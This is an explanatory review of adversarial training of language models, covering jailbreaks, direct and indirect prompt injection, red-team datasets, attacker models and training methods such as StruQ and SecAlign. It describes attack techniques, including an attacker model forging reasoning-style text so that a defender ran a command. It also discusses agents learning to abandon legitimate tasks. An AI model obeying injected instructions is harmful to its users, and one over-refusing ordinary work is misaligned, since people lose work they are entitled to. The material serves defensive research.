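# Adversarial training of language models against manipulation, and what it costs

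## What manipulation of a language model is, and how resistance is measured

Adversarial training means training a language model on attacks so that it behaves correctly when attacked. The attacks are manipulative inputs, meaning text or images that people or other models craft to make the model act against its developer's rules, its user's intent or the evidence. Developers find them by red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail. A model trained on these attacks is called a hardened model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI hardened its model GPT-5.6 with attacks that another OpenAI model wrote.

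Manipulation can do more harm as models take on more tasks. A successful attack on a chatbot makes it write something it should not, while an attack on an agent, meaning a model that reads email, browses the web or runs code through software tools, can make it send its user's files to a stranger.

### The kinds of manipulative input

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get help that the model's rules forbid. Suppose a model for young children has a rule against swear words. A child who wants to see some might ask for a play in which a pirate teaches his parrot to curse. Users commonly try rewording, role-play and indirection. Developers worry about jailbreaks on subjects such as biological weapons or self-harm.

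In a direct prompt injection, a user writes a message intended to override higher-priority instructions. These are usually in the system prompt, the text an application's developer places before each conversation. For example, a museum might tell its guide model to discuss only the collection, and a visitor might then claim that the museum has lifted the restriction and ask for help with a crossword.

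An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page, an email or a file. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a recipe page whose author has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to call the dish the best in the world. The user doesn't see the line and has no part in the manipulation.

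Persuasion targets what the model treats as true. For example, a user insists with growing confidence that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and falsely claims to have a geography degree, until the model abandons its correct answer.

These kinds overlap. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists social engineering among jailbreakers' techniques, so a persuasive story can also get around a rule. Persuasion is distinct here because it targets the model's judgement of the evidence.

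### Why models are open to it

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's question and any web page it retrieves as one stream of text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes prompt injection to the model's lack of a formal way to tell instructions from data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) attributes it to models often giving a system prompt no more weight than text from an untrusted user or third party. The paper proposes an instruction hierarchy, which ranks message sources to settle which instruction the model follows. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still starts from the diagnosis that models can neither separate instructions from data nor rank the sources of instructions.

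Applications label the source of each part of the text, but a model may not rely on these labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites work showing that models may infer who is speaking from the form of a text and ignore its true source. GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, exploited a similar weakness in a test with simulated user data. It wrote a fake search result in the style of the defending model's private reasoning, and the defender treated the passage as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command in it.

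*When Context Gets Root* also describes a route to manipulation that doesn't depend on confusing the model. The harness, the software that assembles the model's context, can copy low-priority content into a high-priority position. It is hard to see how training the model could fix this, because the copied instruction then appears to have genuine authority.

Models are also vulnerable because developers train them to follow instructions, and a model that does this well will follow an attacker's instructions well too. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked ten models from 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to hijack, in part because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it. That was the pattern at the time, but in *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since trained agents that almost never carry out prewritten injections and still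 do their ordinary work about as well as before.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training comes from image classification. Researchers had found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to compute such changes that was fast enough to produce new attacks throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the network. The method finds which direction of change in each pixel raises the network's error, then moves every pixel a small fixed step in that direction.

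Training a network on handwritten digits, with equal weight on ordinary pictures and pictures altered to fool it, cut its error rate on the altered pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on pictures with random changes still misclassified 86% to 90% of pictures altered to fool them, so the benefit came specifically from training on the worst changes.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its general form:

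$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's parameters. A picture x and its correct label y come from the data D, and the loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker may add any change δ from a set S to the picture. The attacker picks the change that most increases this network's loss on this picture (inside the brackets), and training adjusts θ to make the average of those worst-case losses as small as possible (outside the brackets). In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, S allowed each pixel to shift by at most a small fixed amount.

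The objective is appealing because a small loss for every change in S guarantees that no allowed attack fools the network. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking many small steps instead of one large one. Searches from different random starting points ended at very similar losses, which is some evidence, though not proof, that they had not missed much worse attacks nearby. Their best network was still more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, but the figure for a set of small colour photographs was 46%. Rando and colleagues regard even this narrow problem as largely unsolved.

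### What changes when the input is text

Almost every symbol in the objective is harder to define for text than for images. One example is δ, the change an attacker makes to the input. An attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly, using calculus to choose the direction, but can only swap a word for another word, and the network's error signal is a poor guide to which one. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as inefficient, close to random, and prone to produce gibberish. They also reported that people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. That finding is now out of date. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red on tasks from a public injection contest of late 2025, it succeeded in more scenarios than human red-teamers had.

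Defining the set S is a deeper difficulty. With pictures, a limit on pixel changes makes sense because the altered picture should still show the same object. With text, there is no original for the attack to resemble. A model should not explain how to build a bomb however the request is worded, so researchers generally let attackers write anything. Even then, it is unclear what should count as a successful attack. A user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it has obtained a harmful output but has hardly exposed a weakness.

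The correct answer, y, is a label when the input is a photograph of a cat, but whether a paragraph of chemistry amounts to harmful help is a matter of judgement. Researchers usually leave that judgement to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several faults of such judges. Many count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge itself. And a defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get near-perfect scores, because the two miss the same cases.

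Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard even to define what a language model should never reveal, because an attacker can break a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. They are replying to a more optimistic argument, which they also report, that a model could simply withhold certain information in every context, whereas an image classifier must say "cat" for cats and not for anything else.

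Training therefore no longer provides the guarantee. A developer cannot search all possible text, so they replace the inner maximum with the worst attack found so far. A model with low loss on the collected attacks may still have high loss on others, and developers can only find out by experiment how far its resistance extends.

### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this sort, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran on a substantial scale. People could write whatever they liked, whereas most earlier adversarial training of language models used automatic attacks with a ready source of correct answers, or changes so small that the correct answer stayed the same.

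The task was to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any character. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a second, a classifier with 304 million parameters, rejected those that introduced an injury. The team wanted a classifier that would not let a single injury through. They first trained it on about 166,000 labelled story snippets, then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets that contained injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, adding about 12,500 examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that lowered it.

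After all three rounds of training, contractors took about twice as long to find a successful attack. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The attacks that succeeded also seemed milder to the researcher who rated them, though this rested on ten examples per classifier.

Hardening did not change performance on ordinary stories. In a fresh sample of about 100,000 snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. Ziegler and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that hardening did not harm performance, but it also shows no measurable gain on ordinary inputs. The strict threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, both before and after hardening. The worst failures also remained. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they produced snippets with direct, explicit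 injuries that the classifier passed. Doubling the attacker's time is a modest result when the aim is no failures at all, though a small classifier from 2022 is weak evidence about the far larger models that developers harden now.

### Measuring resistance

Minutes per successful attack is a natural measure when the attackers are people paid by the hour. Researchers who study agents mostly count outcomes instead, and Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo for this purpose. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack team chat, gives the agent a user's task, and plants an attacker's instruction in material that the agent will read. The 2024 version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts and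 mailboxes to see whether, for example, the agent transferred money or sent an email. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

Such a test produces three rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of attacked tasks in which the model still does what its user asked. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the model completes with no attack present.

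Suppose an agent faces 100 attacked tasks. It completes 70 as the user wished, carries out the attacker's instruction in 10, and abandons the other 20. Its ASR is 10% and its utility under attack is 70%. If it completes 85 of the same tasks when nobody attacks, its benign utility is 85%. It therefore completes 15 fewer tasks under attack, a larger loss than the ASR alone would suggest. The table compares this invented agent with two others.

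| Agent | Completed | Hijacked | Abandoned | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the example | 70 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 70% |
| A more cautious agent | 55 | 2 | 43 | 2% | 55% |
| An agent that always stops | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The agent that always stops has the best ASR of the three, but it is useless. The cautious agent is harder to judge because it cuts hijackings by four-fifths but also finishes 15 fewer tasks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a hijacking does, which could range from a silly restaurant review to an emptied bank account.

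*Render Before Reading* (2026) measured an attack success rate of zero for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo under the default system prompt. According to the logs, the model had often put off financial actions because the instructions left out details. A zero that comes from inaction shows little about resistance to manipulation, so the experimenters switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. The paper also reports both a strict count, which requires the agent to carry out the attacker's exact goal, and a relaxed count, which includes attempts that fail because the agent got an amount or an account number wrong. The strict count treats those failed attempts as if the agent had resisted.

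Papers also define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti et al. count the user's task as completed only if the attack had no side effects, so no run can count as both completed and hijacked. He et al. count it whenever the agent finishes the user's task, even if the attack also succeeds. If 4 of the 10 hijacked runs in the example had also finished the user's task, utility under attack would be 70% by the first definition and 74% by the second.

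None of these rates fully measures over-refusal, which is refusing or abandoning a legitimate request because it resembles an attack. For example, an email from the IT department that tells staff to change their passwords today looks rather like an injection. An agent can score high on benign utility and still over-refuse in use if the ordinary tasks it was tested on include few emails like that, so researchers test for over-refusal separately.

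### Why refusing is enough in one case and not in the other

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the request itself is what the rules forbid. A model that declines has done all that its developer wants of it in that conversation. (It must still answer everyone else, or it becomes the agent that always stops.)

In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. A user who asks for a summary of forty emails wants it to include anything useful in the email that carries the attack. If the agent halts when it finds the injection, the attacker doesn't get the money or files, but the user gets no summary, and anyone who can send the user an email can stop the agent from working. The user needs the agent to ignore the injected instruction and keep using the text around it.

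This is easy to miss during training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, commonly gives one score to a whole run, which, as He and colleagues point out, does not show which step caused a failure. Agents can then learn to abort whenever material looks suspicious, which lowers their ASR but also the number of tasks they finish.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A success rate also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. A static attack is written in advance and does not adjust to the model under test, while an adaptive attack changes in response to how the defended model behaves. Static attacks are easy to run and repeat, so they are popular for comparing models, but Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. For instance, a model might learn to distrust a single phrase, and an attacker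 who notices this will drop the phrase.

An attack held out of training tests whether resistance extends to new attacks. It is not necessarily adaptive, because whoever wrote it may never have seen the defended model respond.

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses, which He and colleagues distinguish. In the first, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. In the second, the attacker queries the model repeatedly and revises the attack based on what the model did each time. To test agents, He and colleagues use the second kind of attack, with one language model rewriting the injection and another scoring how close each attempt came to succeeding. This can take hundreds of runs for a single task.

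With so many attempts, the ASR depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. The ASR per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The ASR per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and Wallace and colleagues use this measure in *GPT-Red*. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, and the attacker made 100 attempts per scenario, one paper could report an ASR of 2% and another about 87% for the same model.

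Real attackers also learn between attempts. In an OpenAI experiment, an attacker model tried to make a GPT-5-series model break instructions in its system or developer messages. Given the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded in more scenarios when it could read the defender's responses and revise than when it made independent attempts. This advantage grew with the number of queries.

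## Where attack datasets come from and what they contain

Developers get attacks from paid testers, players of online games and contests, logs of real conversations, and language models that they prompt or train to write attacks. To train on an attack, a developer also needs to know what the model should have done and how to tell whether the attack worked.

### What one training record holds

A complete record has five parts: the context (everything else in the model's input, such as a system prompt or a web page), the attack, the attacker's goal, the response the developer wants, and a check for whether the attack succeeded. The table shows these parts for the recipe page with a hidden line and for the child who wants to see swear words.

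| Part | Recipe page | Pirate play |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The user's request for a summary, and the page | A system prompt that forbids swear words |
| Attack | An instruction in white text | A request for a play about a cursing parrot |
| Attacker's goal | The summary calls the dish the best in the world | The reply contains swear words |
| Desired response | An accurate summary without that claim | A play with harmless exclamations |
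| Check | A judge model looks for the claim | A program searches for listed words |

Public datasets often lack some of these parts. Developers can still test a model with an attack that has no desired response, but someone must write that response before they can train the model to imitate it.

### Paid testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This doubled their chances of catching a bad reply and gave Anthropic pairs of replies for training a model that scores harmlessness. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

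A released record contains the conversation, the worker's short description of the plan, the rating, the lowest harmlessness score of any reply, the type and size of the assistant, and an anonymous number for the worker. It doesn't include the reply the assistant should have given.

The pay affected what workers wrote. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so they had a reason to work quickly. Some reused a template that asked for an insult, changing only the group to be insulted. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

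The workers also left some kinds of attack untried. Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. Anthropic's own staff found that asking the assistant to play a malevolent character worked well, but the released data doesn't include such attacks either. Some workers asked for instructions for weapons or drugs, and it was unclear whether they knew enough to judge the answers. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI expects this problem to grow, since more capable models give answers that fewer people can assess.

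### Games and contests

The attacks in *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) come from an online game that simulates a bank. Each player protects an account by writing instructions that tell OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply "access granted" only to a secret code. Other players try to get that reply without knowing the code. The account must open for the right code, because otherwise a player could win with an account that never opened for anyone. The game produced 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct.

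Players studied successful attacks on their own accounts and reused the best parts, so particular strategies spread through the game in waves. One strategy was a role-play, and a later one relied on a rare string that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly. The attacks are therefore less varied than their number suggests, and those that exploit a quirk of one old model are of little use for hardening another.

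For *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) ran a contest with $37,500 in prizes, in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. In each of ten challenges, the model had an ordinary task such as translation, and contestants had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They solved nine within days but never solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

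The organisers released two sets of prompts. In the contest's practice area, 7.7% of 560,161 attempts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts in formal entries. The models were the same, but people experimented in the practice area and mostly entered prompts that had already worked. An attack success rate on a collected dataset therefore depends heavily on which attempts the collectors kept. Incentives also affected which models people attacked. The organisers doubled the points for beating ChatGPT and offered a separate prize for FLAN-T5, and only about a tenth of the practice attempts targeted GPT-3, the remaining model.

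Using a fixed phrase as the goal lets a program check whether an attack succeeded and avoids producing anything harmful. It is less clear how much such attacks reveal about more serious manipulation. Toyer and colleagues adapted three attacks from their game to get three commercial chatbots to tell a joke they normally refused to tell. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, and the other two did no better than irrelevant text.

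### Attacks written by language models

Having people write attacks is slow and expensive, so researchers have also used language models to write them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, a chatbot answer them, and a classifier pick out the offensive answers. They gave the first model a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, and it wrote half a million. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

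To raise the rate, Perez and colleagues trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increased with how offensive the classifier rated the chatbot's reply. The attack success rate per attempt rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply. This is mode collapse, in which an attacker model repeats one successful strategy in new wording. A defender trained on thousands of such questions would mostly learn to handle questions about invisibility.

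A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model reduced the problem. The attacker models then wrote questions about as varied and effective as those that paid people had written for an earlier dataset. But 36% of the people's questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the attacker models'. Perez and colleagues conclude that the two methods find different failures.

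Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, addressed mode collapse by separating the choice of goal from the writing of the attack. A language model first lists many goals, each with its own yes-or-no check. For example, the check for the goal of persuading a user to exercise daily is whether the reply urges daily exercise. Indirect injections need these individual checks because no general classifier can recognise a successful one. Whether a reply in French shows a successful injection, for instance, depends on whether the user or a web page asked for French.

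The attacker model then makes several attempts at each goal. Its reward is a product of scores for success, brevity and, depending on the attempt, closeness to a sample attack or difference from its own earlier attempts. Multiplying the scores means that the attacker cannot make up for neglecting one by doing well on another. The score for difference is:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

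Here $p_T$ is the new attack and $p_t$ an earlier one. The function φ turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and sim measures how similar two lists are. Before comparing the lists, Beutel and colleagues subtract the part of each that reflects the attack's goal. What remains (marked "style") mostly reflects the attack's tactics. The attacker gets a low score if the new attack closely resembles even one earlier attempt, and it cannot raise the score just by changing the goal.

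They tested attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives their jailbreak results. Success is counted per attempt, and a higher diversity figure means more varied tactics. The third attacker uses a method from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which penalises attacks that resemble those in earlier batches.

| Attacker model | Style diversity | Attack success rate |
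|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no further training | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success and brevity | 0.05 | 96% |
| Rewarded for curiosity as well | 0.21 | 69% |
| Rewarded for meeting individual goals | 0.31 | 89% |
| Rewarded for individual goals and varied style | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method gives up some success, as measured by a general classifier for harmful content, for much more variety, which looks like a good trade for training data. But when Beutel and colleagues applied the individual checks instead, the last attacker's success rate was only 3%. It usually got GPT-4 Turbo to write something forbidden, but rarely the content the goal specified. On indirect injections, where the individual check was the only measure of success, the same method succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 2% for the prompted model. Results also varied widely between training runs. *DiveR-CT* (2024)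 adds that rewards for differing from past attacks work at first but weaken as training continues.

### Checking, cleaning and splitting the data

Raw attack data needs a lot of filtering. Toyer and colleagues started with more than 39,000 distinct defences. They removed near-duplicates and discarded long access codes, which were often attacks themselves. They then kept only defences whose correct code worked on at least two of three models, which left 3,839.

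They kept attacks that had beaten at least one account without using its code and that players had tried on more than one account, which left 1,586. They paired these with defences at random, kept the pairs that fooled at least two of the three models, and read through the rest to remove cases where even a well-behaved model might reasonably give the wrong answer. The finished test had 775 cases, plus 569 in which the attacker tries to extract the code.

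This kind of filtering makes the models used for it look less resistant than they are, since the test consists of attacks that beat them. It can also mislead a developer about progress. If the test contains only attacks that beat the old version of a model, almost any new version will score better, even one that is no more resistant in general.

Labelling attacks is harder when their success is a matter of opinion. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations, and compared their ratings with the original worker's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among the four raters was 0.32. The highest agreement was 0.55, among the three reviewers alone when the choice was between success and failure.

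Automatic judges are more consistent, but they can make systematic errors. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* lists an exchange in which someone asks how to tell whether their cat is a good friend. The chatbot politely replies that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier puts the probability that this reply is toxic at 0.987. The reply is wrong, but it doesn't seem toxic. Training on that label would teach the model to avoid harmless questions about pets.

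Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a hardened model fails on 10 of 1,000 attacks, and a judge catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the harmless replies. The judge will count about 60 failures, so the reported ASR will be about 6% instead of 1%. If more training halves the real failures, the reported ASR falls only to about 5.5%. When a judge instead misses harmful replies, developers don't see that those attacks worked, so they don't train against them.

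An attacker model rewarded by a faulty judge will also learn to exploit the judge's faults. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that narrower checks seem to help, though their evidence is anecdotal. Perez and colleagues suggest that when a classifier raises many false alarms, developers should use it only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to confirm.

The last step is to divide the records into a training set and a test set. If a developer does this at random, rewordings of one attack can end up in both. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test attacks are near-copies of training attacks, and the model resists 99% of those but only 70% of the other 600. The measured ASR will be about 18%, while the ASR for new attacks is 30%. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because two attacks can use the same trick in different words.

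Keeping whole groups of related attacks on one side of the train-test split is safer. Beutel and colleagues did this for their injection attacker, building its 4,664 training examples and 1,102 test examples from separate sets of goals. They also trained the attacker on web pages but tested it by placing its injections in the output of other software tools.

### WildTeaming and WildJailbreak

Real conversations are another source of attacks, and they include tricks that testers may not think of. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, draws on two public collections of chatbot logs. The researchers took single-turn conversations that an automatic filter had flagged as harmful and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that made a lightly safety-trained model produce harmful replies. They read around 200 of these prompts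 and identified 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 find those tactics and new ones in the rest. GPT-4 found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters.

The mined prompts contained about six tactics each, while samples from three public safety-training datasets averaged about two. The selection is also biased because it leaves out anything the automatic filter missed and manipulation that builds up over several turns.

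WildTeaming, the attack method, samples a few of these tactics and has a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that have drifted off the subject or become harmless. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming found at least one successful attack for 80% of requests. PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model revises its attack after each attempt, did so for 79%. Finding several distinct attacks on the same request matters more for training data, and the gap there was wider. Averaged over targets of one to five distinct successes within 30 tries, WildTeaming reached 60% and PAIR 45%.

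The researchers used the method to build WildJailbreak, a training dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It has four cells:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 direct requests for harmful help | 50,050 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Adversarial | 82,728 harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks | 78,706 harmless requests rewritten in the same way |

GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal for each plain harmful request, and the researchers reused that refusal for the jailbreak versions. It also wrote helpful answers for the benign prompts, which are included to prevent over-refusal. A plain benign prompt might ask how to eliminate bacteria from raw sushi, which a model reacting to keywords could refuse. An adversarial benign prompt might wrap an innocent question about left-handed people in role-play and invented rules. If every elaborate prompt in training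 ended in a refusal, the model could learn to refuse anything elaborate.

To see what each cell contributed, the researchers trained versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on general instructions plus different parts of the dataset. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that succeeded for direct requests, WildJailbreak's own held-out jailbreaks, and "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which people had written elsewhere. The last column shows the share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts that the model refused.

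| Safety data in training | Direct requests | WildJailbreak attacks | Outside jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four cells | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful cells | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Both plain cells | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Both adversarial cells | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

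Without the benign training data, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in jailbreak style, but its refusals of plain harmless prompts rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%. Training on plain prompts alone protected well against direct harmful requests but did little against jailbreaks. When the model was trained only on adversarial prompts, a fifth of direct harmful requests still succeeded.

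Removing the benign examples from the training data lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak's own attacks from 1.7% to 0.2%, but raised that of outside jailbreaks from 14.0% to 36.7%. Without benign examples, the model probably learned to recognise the style of the training attacks, which helped less against jailbreaks in a different style. When the training data included harmless prompts in the same style, the model had to use the content of the request to tell them from attacks.

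The same procedure produced both the training and test attacks, so the 14.0% is better evidence than the 1.7% of how the model would do against attacks from elsewhere.

Another model was trained on older public safety datasets, including a collection of "Do Anything Now" prompts. Its attack success rate was 27.3% on the test from the same source as those prompts, but 67.7% on WildJailbreak's attacks and 66.0% on direct requests. Such a gap is expected when training and test data share an origin. *WildTeaming at Scale* also attributes the poor results to the quality of the older data. Some of those datasets record which of two replies people preferred, and when both replies are bad, the preferred one is still a poor example to imitate. The researchers had also found replies in their general training data that began with a refusal and then complied, and they removed all refusals from that data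 before their experiments.

The amount of data also mattered. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones produced a clear improvement, but the model needed up to 60,000 safety examples to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts properly.

### Records for agents and longer conversations

WildJailbreak contains single prompts and written replies, but a record for an agent must also include the tools, files and accounts the agent can use. AgentDojo's cases include these, and researchers can easily extend them with new attack text. The indirect injection contest of late 2025 is a newer source of human-written attacks against agents.

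Combining tasks and attacks also produces near-duplicates. AgentDojo pairs each user task with several attacker goals, so a random split of data built this way would often put the same task in both the training and test sets.

Attacks that span several turns are hard to reuse, because each of the attacker's messages responds to what an earlier model said. A hardened model often replies differently at the first turn, and the rest of the saved conversation then no longer makes sense. Developers can train on the saved conversation up to a chosen turn, or have an attacker model write each message as the conversation goes on.

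Attack data also goes out of date. OpenAI notes that red-teaming captures risks at one moment and that publishing a new jailbreak can help people misuse models. Most of the public collections described here come from attacks on models from 2022 to 2024.

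## How fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning use the attacks

After collecting attacks, a developer has to choose an update rule, the procedure that turns each attack into a small change in the model's parameters. The model learns different things from the same attack depending on the rule, which is easiest to see by following one email through all of them.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether an email is trying to sell something. The email advertises a program called Deskbird, and its last line tells any AI system to recommend Deskbird. The assistant might respond in four ways:

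| Response | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Correct | "Yes, it is advertising office software." |
| Hijacked | "Deskbird is the best office software you can buy." |
| Mixed | Both of these sentences |
| Abandoned | "I can't help with this email." |

### Imitating a good answer

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an input together with a response and makes that response more likely. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, used it against prompt injection. Here the input x is the user's question and the email, injection included, and the target y⁺ is the correct answer. The loss is:

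$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The term π_θ(y⁺ | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes the target y⁺ after reading x. The loss is zero if the model is certain to write the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. Because the injection is in the input but doesn't affect the target, training teaches the model to answer as if the last line of the email weren't there.

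The target has to come from somewhere. StruQ uses the answer in the public dataset that supplied the question. He and colleagues instead run the undefended agent on clean material, record the actions it takes when it succeeds, and train it to take the same actions with the injection present. For an agent that takes several steps, the loss adds up one term per step:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)$$

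Here a_t is the recorded action at step t, and H′_t is everything the agent has read and done so far, including the injection. The recording covers only what the agent did when things went well, so it gives no feedback once the agent departs from it.

StruQ uses a program to build its attacks from existing training examples. Half the examples stay clean, to preserve the model's usefulness. In a quarter, the program adds an instruction from another example to the data. In the last quarter, it also puts a fake reply before the added instruction, as though the model had already finished the user's task. Nobody has to write malicious text, because the model should ignore any instruction in the data, even a harmless one.

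StruQ also changes the input format. A program puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, marks the boundary with reserved symbols, and deletes those symbols from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow instructions in the instruction section and ignore any in the data.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral. Before training, the best handwritten attacks succeeded in 96% of cases, and afterwards none succeeded in more than 2%. But an automated attack that uses the model's own gradients to choose its wording still succeeded in 58% of cases against Llama and 56% against Mistral.

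### Preferring one answer to another

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces this weakness to the loss. An image classifier chooses among a few labels, so making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so raising the probability of one correct response has little effect on the probability of the hijacked one.

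The obvious remedy is to put both answers in the loss, with opposite signs. In practice, models trained that way tend to overfit and become incoherent. SecAlign instead uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers already used to teach models which of two replies people prefer:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

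For the Deskbird email, y⁺ is the correct answer and y⁻ is the hijacked one. The model π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training. The first fraction measures how much more likely training has made the correct answer, and the second does the same for the hijacked answer. The constant β, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between them. The function σ turns that difference into a number between 0 and 1.

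At the start both fractions are 1, so the difference inside the brackets is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the correct answer twice as likely and the hijacked answer a thousand times less likely, the difference rises to 0.76 and the loss falls to 0.38. Most of that fall comes from making the hijacked answer less likely. The loss flattens as the difference grows, so training pushes the model away from its starting point less strongly.

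The training pairs are as easy to produce as StruQ's. A program takes an instruction from another example and inserts it into the data. The other example's answer then serves as y⁻, so nobody has to write a hijacked response. The program prepares all the attacks before training starts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a loose substitute for the inner maximum in the min-max objective, since the attacks don't change as the model does. The gradient-based search takes more than half an hour per example, so it was too slow to run during training.

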